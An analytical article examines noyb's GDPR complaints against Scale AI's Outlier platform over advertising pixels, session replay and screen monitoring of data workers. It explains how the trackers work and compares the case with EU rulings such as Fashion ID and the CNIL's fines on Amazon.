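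Recruitment is the most plausible reason for the pixels. Outlier advertises for workers on social media, and the network can use a pixel to see which advertisements led people to sign up. Scale AI might also want a pixel inside the work area, because many people may register and never do a task. If the pixel recorded each worker's first completed task, the company could find out which advertisements attract people who start work.

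Scale AI did not give this reason in its reported statements, and it would justify very little. One report per worker would be enough to measure an advertisement's success, so the page would not need to send the network another report each time the same person opened a task.

Scale AI could also reply that the pixels belong to its public recruitment pages and have nothing to do with paid work. Ghostery, which makes tracker-blocking software, detected trackers from Meta, X and TikTok on about 60% of the pages it observed on Outlier's website. That figure does not separate public pages from the ones where people do tasks, so it is consistent with either account. noyb's browser logs matter because noyb says they come from workers using the platform.

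If the pixels did run on task pages, they could undermine the secrecy that Scale AI gives as a reason for watching its workers. A pixel that sent Facebook the address of an OpenAI project page would pass information about one client's project to Meta, a rival client. Meta could learn what OpenAI was working on if the address included the project's name or a description of the task, but it would learn almost nothing from a string of random characters.

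## What the trackers send, and to whom

The published evidence supports fairly well the claim that advertising networks learn that a particular person uses Outlier. It leaves open whether they learn about particular tasks, and it does not establish that they can read the work. Both headlines Euronews gave its story about the complaints go further than the first claim. The headline on the article asks why Big Tech should "know what you're working on", which might take no more than the name of a project. The one on social media links says "see your tasks", which suggests that a network can read the physics problem and the worker's answer.

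### How a pixel works

The name comes from an older method, in which a web page contained an invisible image one pixel wide that the browser had to fetch from the network's server. Most pixels are now small programs. On a page with a Facebook pixel, this is what usually happens:

1. The site's owner adds a few lines of Facebook's code to the page.
2. When someone opens the page, the browser runs those lines and fetches a larger program from Facebook's server. The browser has to give its IP address to get a reply, and it normally also gives the name of the site it is on.
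3. The program runs inside the page, so it can read the page's full address, its title and the address of the page the visitor came from. It also looks for a cookie, a small file that can hold a number identifying the browser.
4. The browser sends these details to Facebook in a second request.
5. Facebook looks for the identifier in its own records. If the visitor has logged in to Facebook in the same browser, the identifier may lead to an account with a name.

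The visitor doesn't have to click on anything and sees no sign that this is happening.

When a page fetches something from another site, current browsers usually tell that site which website the visitor is on, but not which page. This gives little protection against a pixel, because its program can copy the full address from the page and send it as ordinary data.

Matching a request to a person is less reliable, because Safari and Firefox restrict the cookies that networks use to recognise a browser across sites, and some workers have no account with the network. But a site's owner can let the pixel send a scrambled version of the visitor's email address, which the network compares with scrambled versions of its own users' addresses. Ghostery's *outlier.ai*, a page of statistics about the trackers on Outlier's website, lists another method, fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its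 properties.

### An invented request, field by field

Suppose a worker in Vienna opens a physics task just after two in the afternoon, on a page with a tracking pixel. The request in this table is invented, not taken from the complaints or anyone's browser log.

| Field | Invented value | What the network could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page address | /projects/physics-ranking/tasks/7f3a91 | The worker is ranking answers about physics |
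| Page title | Outlier: current task | The worker has a task open |
| Referring page | /dashboard | The worker came from the list of available tasks |
| IP address | 203.0.113.27 | The internet provider and a rough location |
| Identifier | 60417735 | Whether this browser has sent earlier requests, and perhaps whose it is |
| Time | 14:05:12 | When the worker opened the page |

If the network could link the identifier to an account, it could infer that the account's holder was ranking physics answers on Outlier at 14:05. It would not learn the question, the two answers, which one the worker preferred, or the pay. It would learn who the client was only if the project's name revealed it.

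Two words in the address, "physics" and "ranking", reveal most of what the network could learn about the task. If Scale AI's engineers had used /tasks/7f3a91 instead, the network would know that the worker had opened a task, but not what kind.

Even an address like that is informative if it is sent often enough. Nine requests between two and five o'clock, about twenty minutes apart, would suggest an afternoon of nine tasks. A month of requests would show which days the person works, how late, and roughly how fast. This could matter to someone who hasn't told their other employer about Outlier, although nobody has accused a network of passing such information to employers.

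### What the browser logs contain

noyb's evidence about real requests comes from HAR files, the logs in which a browser saves every request it sent and every answer it received. Making one takes no special equipment. The worker opens the browser's developer tools, starts recording, uses the site as usual and saves the result.

According to EconoTimes, the worker's browser in the Dutch case contacted seven tracking services: Google, LinkedIn, Fullstory, Segment, PostHog, Sprig and Run.app. Any customer of Google's cloud service can run a program on the Run.app domain, so the recipient there could be Scale AI itself or one of its suppliers.

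That list includes LinkedIn but neither Facebook nor TikTok. Those two appear in noyb's broader allegation, which, according to Popular AI, covers TikTok, LinkedIn, Facebook, Sprig and Datadog. noyb alleges that these trackers send information such as IP addresses, identifiers and page details while people use Outlier. A dated log from one worker's browser reportedly includes LinkedIn, but the press accounts contain nothing as specific about Facebook or TikTok.

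Segment collects information from a website once and forwards it to whichever other services the site's owner has selected. It can forward the information from its own servers, in which case the browser's log would contain a request to Segment but none to the final recipient. Facebook, for example, could have received data about the Dutch worker even if the worker's browser never contacted Facebook. Whether it did depends on how Scale AI set up Segment, which can't be determined from the log.

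Ghostery's statistics help because Ghostery has no part in the dispute. They give the share of pages on Outlier's site on which each tracker appeared, here at three dates before the complaints:

| Tracker | July 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segment | 75% | 92% | 88% |
| Facebook | 47% | 61% | 51% |
| Fullstory | 47% | 62% | 51% |
| TikTok | 45% | 58% | 47% |
| Datadog | 25% | 42% | 47% |
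| Sprig | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| LinkedIn Ads | 6% | 6% | 7% |

Facebook and TikTok were therefore on the site in some form long before noyb filed its complaints. The statistics do not separate task pages from recruitment pages. But the figures for Facebook and Fullstory both rose by about 14 points and then fell by about ten, and they were within a percentage point of each other at all three dates. The simplest explanation is that the same pages load both.

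If that is right, and if Fullstory was recording people doing tasks, as the French complaint alleges, then Facebook's pixel was probably on task pages too. This is an inference from averages, and it is weakened by the fact that Fullstory also works on ordinary public pages, where it could record someone filling in an application form. Still, it gives a regulator a reason to ask Scale AI which pages loaded each tracker.

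LinkedIn comes first in Steinfeld Leiser's question, but its advertising tracker appeared on only about one page in fifteen. The tracker could still reach every worker if it were on a page they all had to use, such as the login page. LinkedIn would then learn when people started work, but nothing about their tasks.

Ghostery also counted almost ten trackers per page load in April but only about two "tracking requests". This suggests that many of the trackers on a page were not sending anything Ghostery classes as tracking at the time. Some trackers have routine purposes, such as Datadog's tool, which is mainly for finding out why a page is slow or broken.

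### Sixteen trackers or nineteen

The October study counted 16 pieces of software, while the complaints mention up to 19 trackers. *Zuckerbergs gullgutt overvåker europeiske IT-arbeidere* (Bech-Nielsen, 2026) also gives 16. The Norwegian technology site Digi published that article ten days before noyb filed. None of the press accounts explains the difference between 16 and 19.

The two numbers may not count the same things. According to Carrer, the study's 16 include systems that record biometric data, which sounds more like identity-check software than a pixel. The complaints treat the identity checks as a separate grievance. Also, 19 is a maximum, so some of the five workers may have had fewer.

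Counts also change with the date and the method, so two careful people could easily arrive at different totals. Ghostery listed 38 trackers on Outlier's site in July 2025, 35 in February 2026, and 32 in April. Seven of those 32 belong to Google and three to X. Counting each company once gives 22, and leaving out the companies that only host files reduces that to 19. The number in the complaints is also 19, probably by coincidence.

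The number of trackers matters much less than what they send and to whom. A site with two trackers, one of which sent task names to Facebook, would be worse for its workers than a site with nineteen that only measured loading times.

Carrer and Bech-Nielsen also write that the software registers activity on social media. A pixel on Outlier's pages sends information from Outlier to the social network and does not let Scale AI read what a worker posts on Facebook. When people log in to Outlier with a Facebook account, Scale AI does receive their name, email address, country of residence and age range from Facebook, according to Outlier's September 2025 privacy policy. If the researchers mean that Scale AI watches workers' social media activity more generally, they would need a different kind of evidence.

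### How session replay works

Session replay software reconstructs what happened on a web page without filming the screen. When a page opens, the supplier's code copies its structure, including the text, boxes and buttons. It then records each change to the page, along with clicks, scrolling, cursor positions and typing, and the time of each. A player at the supplier's end redraws the page and repeats the events in order, which looks like a film of the session. Web designers use these replays to find out, for example, why many people abandon a form halfway through.

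According to the French complaint, as reported by EconoTimes, Fullstory logged cursor activity and keyboard input, with network requests every few seconds. Bot Mutiny, summarising Reuters, describes trackers "recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds". The interval is probably how often the data is sent, because such tools usually record events as they happen and send them in batches. At one transmission every five seconds, a twenty-minute task would produce 240 transmissions.

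Bot Mutiny reports that DiPLab found the resulting file could be turned into a video that replays a work session from start to finish. The video would show the order in which a worker read two answers, where the cursor hovered, and how long the worker took to decide. It would cover only the Outlier page, because Fullstory's code cannot access other tabs or programs.

The keystrokes, the most detailed data in the dispute, therefore allegedly went to Fullstory, an analytics supplier. The press accounts do not say that LinkedIn, Facebook or TikTok received them. Fullstory sells website software and would normally handle the data on Scale AI's instructions. The advertising networks have more reason to want data about people for their own purposes, but they allegedly received much less detailed information.

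Neither EconoTimes nor Bot Mutiny reports whether Scale AI masked the text. Fullstory and other session replay suppliers let customers replace letters with meaningless symbols before the data leave the browser. With masking, Fullstory might have known that a worker typed 600 characters in four minutes, deleted a third of them and then paused for 90 seconds, but not what the words were. Without masking, the recording could include the whole prompt and every abandoned draft.

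An unmasked recording could also include the chatbot's answers, because the software copies the page as well as the typing. Those answers might come from a client's unreleased model, so Scale AI had a commercial reason to mask the text, apart from any concern for its workers' privacy. DiPLab presumably knows whether Scale AI masked the text, since anyone who plays the recording can see whether the words are legible.

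Scale AI's statement about keystrokes does not settle this, because it concerns the company's own screen-monitoring tool and not Fullstory.

### What a HAR file leaves open

A HAR file is good evidence that a browser sent a particular request to a particular server at a particular time. It often also contains the fields that the browser sent, such as the page address. According to the ChatGPT analysis that Hetzscholdt published, the researchers examined traffic from 11 workers, which is a reasonable sample for establishing what a website does.

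HAR files are plain text, so the person who saved one could alter it, and Scale AI may ask how the workers and researchers kept theirs. Since late 2024, Chrome's ordinary export has left out cookies to keep people from accidentally sharing their login details. A file saved that way could show that the browser contacted LinkedIn without including the cookie that would have identified the user to LinkedIn.

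A larger gap is that the file may not show what a worker agreed to beforehand. A request to LinkedIn looks much the same whether the worker accepted advertising cookies, refused them, or was never asked. But consent tools commonly store a visitor's choices in a cookie, which the browser sends back to the site with later requests. If the file includes cookies, a regulator might be able to read the worker's choice there.

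Ghostery detected OneTrust, a common consent tool, on about 3% of Outlier's pages in July 2025 and about 1% in April 2026. These figures don't measure how often Outlier asked for consent. Many companies load such tools only for visitors from places where the law requires them, and Outlier has workers worldwide. Outlier may also use a consent tool that Ghostery doesn't recognise.

The log also can't show what LinkedIn did with the data after receiving it. LinkedIn might have failed to match the request to anyone and discarded it, or added it to a member's advertising profile and kept it for years. The worker's browser would have recorded the same request either way.

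### Using Outlier, doing a task and reading the work

The evidence that networks learn who uses Outlier is fairly strong. Outlier's own policy says that the company shares personal information with social networks and advertising networks. Ghostery found their trackers on the site, and the Dutch worker's log contains a connection to LinkedIn. It remains unproven that a network connects such a request to a particular account. However, when workers log in to Outlier with a Facebook account, Facebook learns that they use Outlier even without a tracking pixel.

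The claim that networks learn which task someone is doing also requires that the pixel ran on a task page and that the details it sent identified the task. noyb alleges that trackers sent "page details", which could mean a descriptive address like the invented one above or a string of random characters. Neither EconoTimes nor Popular AI quotes an address from a log or says which page the Dutch worker had open. Steinfeld Leiser's question is about this claim, so one real address from a task page would support noyb's case more than any further count of trackers.

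No published account reports that an advertising network received the text of a task. Pixels don't normally copy the body of a page, but some can report the label on a button that a visitor clicks. Facebook's does so unless the site's owner turns the feature off. If a worker ranked two answers by clicking a button marked "Answer A is better", Facebook could in principle receive those words, but not the answers themselves. There is no public evidence that this happened on Outlier, though a full log would show whether it did.

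### Meta as owner, client and recipient

The differences between these claims matter most for Meta, because it could learn about workers in several ways. As a client, it buys finished tasks, so it can see the work on its own projects with or without a pixel. Outlier's policy also allows Scale AI to give clients a worker's name and details from a CV. As the owner of Facebook, Meta allegedly receives page reports that it may be able to connect to an account.

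If Meta's AI division received a list naming the chemists on one of its projects, and its advertising division held a record of Facebook users who had visited Outlier, someone with access to both could in principle use the names to find the chemists' Facebook accounts. But nobody has published evidence that Meta has done this, and it has little apparent reason to. It can judge the chemists' work by reading it, and it would already know from the list that they use Outlier.

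Meta's 49% stake probably does not make it one of the "affiliates" with which Outlier's policy lets Scale AI share workers' information. The policy gives Smart Ecosystem as an example of an affiliate. In contracts, that word usually means companies under common control, which normally requires more than half of the votes. If Meta did receive workers' data as an owner, Scale AI would have to explain which clause allowed it.

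The more realistic concern is that a pixel on the task pages of a client that competes with Meta could reveal something about that client's project to Meta. A regulator would still need Meta's records to find out whether the information ever left the advertising system.

### Who answers for an embedded pixel

In July 2019, the EU's Court of Justice rejected much of an argument that Scale AI might make, which is that the pixels belong to the networks and the networks decide what their code collects. The case was about Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button caused each visitor's browser to send Facebook an IP address and other technical data as soon as the page loaded, whether or not the visitor clicked it or had a Facebook account. A consumer association sued the shop.

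The court decided that Fashion ID was a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and transmitting the data, even though the shop never had access to it. By putting the button on its pages, the shop let Facebook obtain data it would not otherwise have had. Both companies benefited commercially, since the button gave the shop's products more publicity on Facebook.

The court also held that Fashion ID was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it had no say in that. Fashion ID did have to inform its visitors about the part it was responsible for, and it needed its own legal ground for that part.

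The ruling was based on the law that preceded the GDPR, but the definition of a controller is nearly the same in both. The case closely resembles Outlier's. If Scale AI added pixels to its pages to advertise for workers, it enabled workers' browsers to send data to LinkedIn and gained from it. Scale AI would then be jointly responsible for that transmission, even if it never saw the data.

Fashion ID also helps Scale AI in one respect, because the limit the court set roughly matches the company's disclaimer about what advertising networks do with the data. noyb's complaints name only Scale AI, so even if noyb wins completely on the pixels, what LinkedIn, Facebook and TikTok did with the data might go unexamined.

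Fullstory, by contrast, was a processor if it handled the recordings only on Scale AI's instructions. Scale AI would then answer for the session replay as the controller, and could share less responsibility with others for it than for any of the other alleged tracking. The session replay allegation also concerns the most detailed data.

Austria's regulator, which has two of the five complaints, ruled on 16 March 2023 that the use of a large social media company's tracking pixel was illegal, as Thielova (2023) reported for OneTrust in *Austrian DSB ruling on international data transfers via tracking tools*. That case, one of a series of 101 complaints by noyb, was about sending data to the United States. The EU adopted new arrangements for such transfers later that year, so the regulator could not simply repeat its reasoning. Thielova notes that the regulator had mentioned no fine.

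### Records that would settle the matter

The regulators could resolve most of the technical dispute with existing material, starting with complete HAR files from task pages, including cookies and the contents of each request. The real addresses in these files would show whether a network received the name of a project or a random string. The files would also show whether the data sent to Fullstory was masked.

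A regulator could also make its own logs by asking Scale AI for a test account, opening the same task page once after accepting every cookie and once after refusing them, and comparing the requests. This would show only how the site works now, and Scale AI may have changed it since May. To investigate the earlier period, the regulator would need the consent logs, with the date and content of each choice the five workers made.

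Scale AI's settings would show much of what is still unknown. Companies often manage their trackers with a central tool that keeps old versions of its rules. Scale AI may use one, since Ghostery found Google's tag, which can be part of such a tool, on about four fifths of Outlier's pages. The old versions could show which pages loaded the LinkedIn pixel on 22 May 2026 and which details it was set to send. The settings in Segment would show whether Scale AI forwarded anything to other companies without going through the user's browser.

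The recipients hold the remaining evidence, and workers can ask them for some of it. Facebook has a page that shows users which businesses have reported their activity to it. A worker with a Facebook account could check in a few minutes whether Outlier is among them, though the page gives only a summary.

TikTok's records can be much more detailed, as noyb discovered in an earlier case. According to PPC Land, where Rijo publishes, a TikTok user downloaded his data in August 2024 and found a file of his activity outside TikTok. He asked for more, and in December the company sent tables listing individual events in other companies' apps, such as opening an app or adding a product to a basket. Several rows recorded his use of the gay dating app Grindr. The data also covered his use of LinkedIn, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025).

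The case shows that a network can link a person's individual actions elsewhere to a named user's file. It does not prove that TikTok holds anything similar about Outlier's workers, because the data in that case came from phone apps and reached TikTok through an intermediary, AppsFlyer. If the five workers have TikTok accounts, they could make the same request. Rows recording their visits to Outlier would support the claim that TikTok knew they used the platform, and a row containing a task's address would support noyb's larger claim.

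## Whether consent or business need can justify the monitoring

Even if the browser logs are accurate and a pixel did report task pages to LinkedIn, Scale AI could have acted lawfully if it had a legal ground. It cited consent in its public reply, according to EconoTimes, and legitimate interests in its notice about the screen-monitoring tool. Popular AI notes that clicking the browser's prompt to choose a screen or window lets the sharing start, but Scale AI does not treat that click as consent under the GDPR.

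Outlier takes much the same position in its privacy policy of September 2025. A table there lists only contract, legitimate interests and legal obligation as legal grounds for 14 purposes, never consent. For promoting the platform, Outlier cites an interest in giving workers "product and service updates" and information on related products, which fits a newsletter better than a report to TikTok.

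The two positions are compatible if Scale AI means consent in the everyday sense. A bank's customer may sign a form that mentions fraud checks, but the bank would run them whatever the customer thought. The difference matters legally because people can withdraw consent at any time without giving a reason. To object to a use based on legitimate interests, they normally have to explain what is special about their situation, and the company can continue if it has compelling reasons. Direct marketing is an exception, since an objection ends it. If consent proves invalid, a company usually can't switch to legitimate interests, because it had to tell people its legal ground when it collected the data.

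### What counts as consent

Under the GDPR, consent has to be specific, so one click on "I accept the terms" cannot cover a pixel, a session replay and a face check together. It also has to be informed. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Planet49, a German lottery site, had not obtained consent by ticking the cookie box for its visitors in advance. The court also held that a site must tell visitors how long its cookies last and whether other companies can access them. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the company must be able to prove that the person agreed.

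The hardest requirement for Scale AI to meet is that consent must be freely given. According to the GDPR's preamble, people do not consent freely if they cannot refuse without suffering for it, and consent is doubtful where one side has much more power than the other. In its 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which includes the national regulators, considers employees unlikely to be able to refuse their employer freely. It advises employers to use another legal basis for most of what they do with staff data.

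The board does allow exceptions. In its example, a film crew wants to film part of an office, and employees who would rather not appear can sit at equivalent desks elsewhere in the building without penalty. The equivalent on Outlier would be a worker who declines screen monitoring and gets an unmonitored project with similar tasks and pay. Workers who refuse can look for unmonitored projects, but Scale AI's reported terms don't guarantee that they will find one.

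### Whether a freelancer is free to refuse

Scale AI can argue that its workers are freer than employees. An employee who refuses an instruction may lose their job, while an Outlier worker who refuses monitoring loses one project and keeps the account. The worker can also take tasks from Mercor or another competitor the same day. Such conditions are normal in freelance work. For example, a translator may have to sign a confidentiality agreement before receiving confidential documents, and few people would say that the client forced the translator to sign.

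This argument is weaker when other tasks are scarce, as interviewees in the October study said they were. Unpaid training also makes it harder to refuse. Someone who spends four hours learning a project's instructions before finding out that it requires monitoring would lose those hours by refusing. The translator, by contrast, sees the confidentiality agreement before starting.

How freely workers can refuse therefore depends partly on what share of the available hours monitored projects provide, a figure Scale AI has. If the share is a tenth, refusing costs a worker at most a tenth of their income, assuming equal pay, but if it is nine tenths, refusing is close to leaving the platform. Some workers can also refuse more freely than others, and a company that relies on consent needs it to be valid for each of them, so legitimate interests was probably a safer legal basis for the screen-monitoring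 tool.

Consent is much easier to defend for an advertising pixel. No task depends on the pixel, so Scale AI could let workers refuse it without penalty. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice similarly held that users must be able to refuse uses of their data that the service does not need without giving up the service altogether. If Outlier has a cookie banner with a working refusal button, a worker who clicks "accept" may well have consented freely, even if they badly need the job.

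### The separate rule for trackers

Trackers also fall under an older law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. Since a revision in 2009, its Article 5(3) has required consent before anyone stores information on a person's device or reads information already there. The exceptions are for what is needed purely to transmit a message over a network and what is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested. A cookie that keeps a worker logged in to Outlier needs no consent, because the site would otherwise ask for the password on every page.

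Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions, so a company with an excellent business reason for a tracker can still break the rule if it does not ask for consent. The table in Outlier's policy therefore cannot justify the advertising pixels, however broadly Scale AI reads it. A worker who opens a physics task has requested that task, and the page can deliver it without TikTok's pixel.

France's regulator, the CNIL, applied the rule in December 2020, when it fined Amazon €35 million over cookies on Amazon.fr. According to CNIL's *Cookies*, the site placed many advertising cookies on visitors' computers as soon as they arrived. The regulator decided that such cookies were not essential to the service and so needed prior consent. It also found that the site's banner did not inform visitors clearly. On 27 June 2022 the Conseil d'État (2022), France's highest administrative court, upheld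 the fine.

If noyb's logs record LinkedIn's tracker reading or storing anything on a worker's device before the worker agreed, the French complaint would closely resemble that case. If the worker had accepted advertising cookies first, the dispute would be about whether the banner gave enough information, which would be much harder to decide than a case of tracking without any consent. A banner that mentioned "advertising partners" but did not make clear that the tracking would continue during paid tasks might not be enough.

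Session replay probably needs consent too. In guidelines completed in 2024, the European Data Protection Board interprets "reading" broadly enough to include code that instructs a browser to send back information from the device, which would cover typing and cursor movements. Some regulators, including the CNIL, exempt simple audience measurement that produces only anonymous statistics for the site's owner, but that exemption would not cover a replay of one person's session.

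The same broad interpretation could also apply to Scale AI's own screen-monitoring tool, since a screenshot is information from the worker's device. Scale AI would have to show that the screenshots are strictly necessary for a service the worker requested. It could argue that the worker chose a monitored project and that the project cannot run without screenshots. The worker could answer that they had asked for paid work, and that the screenshots were for Scale AI and its client. Scale AI has the weaker argument, because regulators usually judge strict necessity from the user's point of view. noyb's complaints do not raise this point.

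### Three tests for legitimate interests

Legitimate interests involves three tests (a genuine interest, necessity and balance), and a company has to pass all of them.

The company's interest can be purely commercial. The Dutch regulator, which has one of the five complaints, used to deny this, and fined the Dutch tennis association €525,000 for selling its members' data to sponsors. In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in that case that a commercial interest can qualify if it is lawful. But the court also said the association could have asked its members beforehand whether they wanted their details passed on. Necessity is therefore a strict test, and a company may fail it if a less intrusive method would have worked about as well.

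The balance depends heavily on what people could expect. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2025) considered a seller of French train tickets that required online customers to say whether they were "Monsieur" or "Madame". The court cited the passage in the GDPR's preamble that links legitimate interests to people's reasonable expectations, given their relationship with the company. It held that a company cannot rely on an interest that it did not tell people about when it collected their data. Scale AI may therefore have to show that it told workers about the particular interest behind each tool.

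#### An advertising pixel on a task page

Finding out which advertisements bring in workers is a genuine interest, so the pixel would pass the first test. It would probably fail the second, because one report per worker would be enough. Workers' expectations would also count against it. People who watch videos on TikTok may expect TikTok to track what they watch, but they have less reason to expect it to know when they are working for another company. Even if Scale AI passed all three tests, it would still need consent under the ePrivacy rule.

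#### A session replay used to find faults

Suppose the "submit" button fails on 1% of tasks, and workers lose both the work and the pay. A replay might show engineers what went wrong, which an error message often doesn't. This reason for monitoring is easier to defend than the reason for the pixel, because workers also want the bug fixed.

The need for replays does not justify recording everyone. If workers complete 10,000 tasks a day, the button fails about 100 times. Recording one session in fifty would capture about two of those failures a day, or 14 a week, which should be enough to find the fault. The engineers could also mask the text, since they only need to see that a worker pressed the button and nothing happened. A masked sample could pass all three tests if Scale AI deleted it once the engineers had fixed the button. Recording every session unmasked would almost certainly fail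 at least one. Scale AI would probably still need consent to collect the replays in either case.

Catching people who paste answers from a chatbot is a different purpose, and Scale AI would have to tell workers about it separately. It might not need a replay for this, since a small program could flag any answer in which 300 words appeared within a second and record nothing about the rest of the session.

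#### A screen image every minute on a confidential project

Here Scale AI's interest, in preventing cheating and leaks, is strongest. The harder question is whether it needs a picture every minute.

Suppose a worker opens a chatbot for two minutes during every twenty-minute task. One picture a minute would catch this every time. One picture every five minutes would catch it in about 40% of tasks, but would have a 99% chance of catching it at least once in an afternoon of nine tasks. Scale AI could therefore take a fifth as many pictures and still catch almost every worker who cheats this often. A leak may happen only once and take thirty seconds, so one picture every five minutes would catch it only one time in ten, and one picture a minute only half the time. Frequent pictures are therefore easier to justify on a project with an unreleased model than on one where the only risk is cheating.

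Workers start the tool themselves, which counts in Scale AI's favor, but the screenshots can include other people's messages, and a worker can lose pay over a single screenshot. A regulator might accept the tool on secret projects but not on ordinary ones. It might also ask whether a person reviews the screenshot before Scale AI withholds pay.

The results differ because the three tools relate to the work differently. The screenshot can help protect the project, the replay can help Scale AI fix the page, and the pixel mainly helps Scale AI advertise.

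### Screenshots at a French estate agency

The closest published decision on screen images comes from the CNIL, the French regulator that has one of the noyb complaints. On 19 December 2024 it fined a real estate company €40,000. The company had installed software on the computers of some employees who worked from home. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the software took screenshots and checked for inactivity at intervals of 3 to 15 minutes, and the company could deduct pay for inactive time.

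The CNIL objected to the inactivity timer partly because it did not measure work. Someone on the phone or in a meeting may go a quarter of an hour without touching the keyboard, as may a physicist on Outlier who is checking a proof on paper. The CNIL also objected to the screenshots because they could capture private emails, messages or passwords. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reports that they breached data minimisation, the GDPR's rule against collecting more data than a purpose requires. In *France*, an article on the case, lawyer Nana Botchorichvili writes that, in the CNIL's view, remote work cannot justify permanent surveillance.

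Like Scale AI, the company argued that workers had an alternative. HR Policy Global reports that the company said it had explained the software to employees orally, and that they could record their hours by hand instead without negative consequences. If that option was real, it was better than the one Scale AI offers, because the employees kept the same work. The company still lost, and Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists breaches of the rules on legal grounds, information, security and advance risk assessment, as well as data minimisation.

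The company said the monitoring lasted 11 weeks, whereas Arthur Cox (2025), an Irish law firm, says the software was used from September 2021 to October 2022. The fine also covered more than the screenshots. TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 1-15 Feb 2025* (2025) describes cameras that continuously recorded staff with sound, including in a break area. The CNIL also considered the company's small size and turnover when it set the amount.

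In an eight-hour day, Scale AI's tool would take about 480 screenshots of an Outlier worker's screen on a monitored project, while the French software would have taken 32 to 160 per employee at the estate agency. Scale AI's best answer is that its tool has a different purpose. The estate agency wanted to know whether people were working, which a screenshot shows badly. Scale AI also wants to know whether a chatbot is doing the work and whether secrets are leaving the project, which a screenshot can sometimes show quite well. This answer is less convincing where Scale AI uses the tool to check hours, and weak on projects that pay a fixed price per task, where there are no hours to check.

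### Amazon's warehouse scanners

A year before the estate agency decision, on 27 December 2023, the CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. The company runs Amazon's large French warehouses, where workers use hand-held scanners to record each item they store, pick or pack. The scans produced many statistics on each worker, including 43 indicators of quality, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. A supervisor could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items in the past hour and any interruptions.

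Amazon said that the data let it move people between tasks when orders peaked. The CNIL accepted that such a business needs close management, but decided that three of the indicators were unlawful because they went further than Amazon's legitimate interests could justify. Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État disagreed with the CNIL on all three, as PPC Land reports.

| Indicator | What it recorded | CNIL, 2023 | Conseil d'État, 2025 |
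| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Stow machine gun" | An item stored less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | Unlawful, because it monitored storage work to the second | Lawful, because it flagged possible errors and did not make anyone work faster |
| "Idle time" | A scanner inactive for ten minutes or more | Unlawful, because workers might have to justify any interruption | Lawful, because it ignored shorter pauses |
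| "Latency" | Inactivity of one to ten minutes, around scheduled breaks | Unlawful, for the same reason | Lawful, because it covered only the moments just before and after breaks |

Amazon still lost on storage. It had kept all the indicators for 31 days and used them for many purposes, from coaching to weekly assessments. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that supervisors could have managed with live data and selected weekly totals. The court agreed that Amazon had not shown why it needed every indicator for so long. The court reduced the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings. The reduced fine also covered faults that Amazon did not contest, including poor information for temporary workers and weak security for its video cameras.

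The court's decision helps Scale AI in principle, because it shows that a company can rely on legitimate interests to monitor work closely and even time interruptions. The "stow machine gun" resembles a program that flags an answer pasted in a second, since both detect unusually fast actions that may indicate a mistake or a shortcut. The estate agency decision predates the court's ruling, so the CNIL may now have to be more tolerant of inactivity timers than it was in 2024, at least those triggered only after ten minutes.

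However, the ruling upheld the indicators because they were narrow. Each recorded one kind of event, whereas a screen image records whatever is on the screen. The part of the ruling on storage could also hurt Scale AI. The company keeps ordinary images for seven days, compared with Amazon's 31, but it keeps video for 90. Video of someone's screen is far more revealing than a list of scan times, so Scale AI would need a good explanation for keeping it almost three times as long.

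Neither French case helps to decide whether the pixels can be justified. Amazon and the estate agency collected data to manage their own staff, and nobody accused them of sending data about their employees' work to Facebook.

### Employees and freelancers

Most of this reasoning applies to freelancers, because the GDPR covers them too. Their private messages are just as private as an employee's when a screenshot captures them. In the Amazon case, the CNIL counted temporary workers along with employees.

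Some of this reasoning applies less easily to freelancers. The Conseil d'État weighed Amazon's interests against its employees' privacy and their right to healthy and safe working conditions. Freelancers have the same right to privacy but may not have the same rights at work. The 2020 guidance on consent also concerns employers in particular, though the board says that similar imbalances exist elsewhere. noyb describes platform workers as vulnerable, which might persuade a regulator to treat them like employees. But according to PPC Land, the Conseil d'État held that the vulnerability of Amazon's workers was relevant only to whether the CNIL should publish its decision, not to whether Amazon had broken the law.

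Freelancers have a stronger argument against monitoring than employees do in one respect. An employer pays for time and may direct how people use it, but a company that says it buys finished work from independent contractors has less reason to watch them produce it. Close monitoring also makes the contractors look more like employees. Scale AI can answer that some risks, such as leaks, do not show up in the finished work.

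In November 2024, Italy's regulator fined Foodinho, the Italian company of the delivery platform Glovo, €5 million for unlawfully using the data of more than 35,000 couriers, who had freelance contracts. Among other things, the app had sent couriers' locations to other companies, even when the couriers were not working. Couriers' movements are more sensitive than the address of a task page, but the decision suggests that arguing its workers are freelancers would not help Scale AI much in Italy.

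### The Digital Omnibus proposal

These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Where a tracker involves personal data, the package would move the consent rule into the GDPR and add exceptions for measuring a site's audience and for keeping a service secure. Sites would have to let people refuse with a single click, and could not ask them again for six months. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal and can change it substantially.

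The Commission's text would do little to justify the advertising pixels, because advertising is not among the new exceptions. The exception for audience measurement covers only aggregated information for the site's own use, so a replay of one worker's session would not qualify. Scale AI could argue more plausibly that screenshots fall under the security exception because they protect a confidential project. But that exception concerns the security of the service or the device, and a worker who asks a chatbot for help does not threaten either.

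New rules normally apply only from the day they take effect, so they would not retroactively legalize a request made on 22 May 2026. Fines may be an exception, because EU law sometimes lets an accused company benefit from a milder rule adopted later.

### Documents that could decide the question

For the pixels, regulators would need the exact wording of the cookie banner and the record of what the five workers clicked. The wording would show whether the banner named LinkedIn and whether a worker could have guessed that the tracking continued on task pages.

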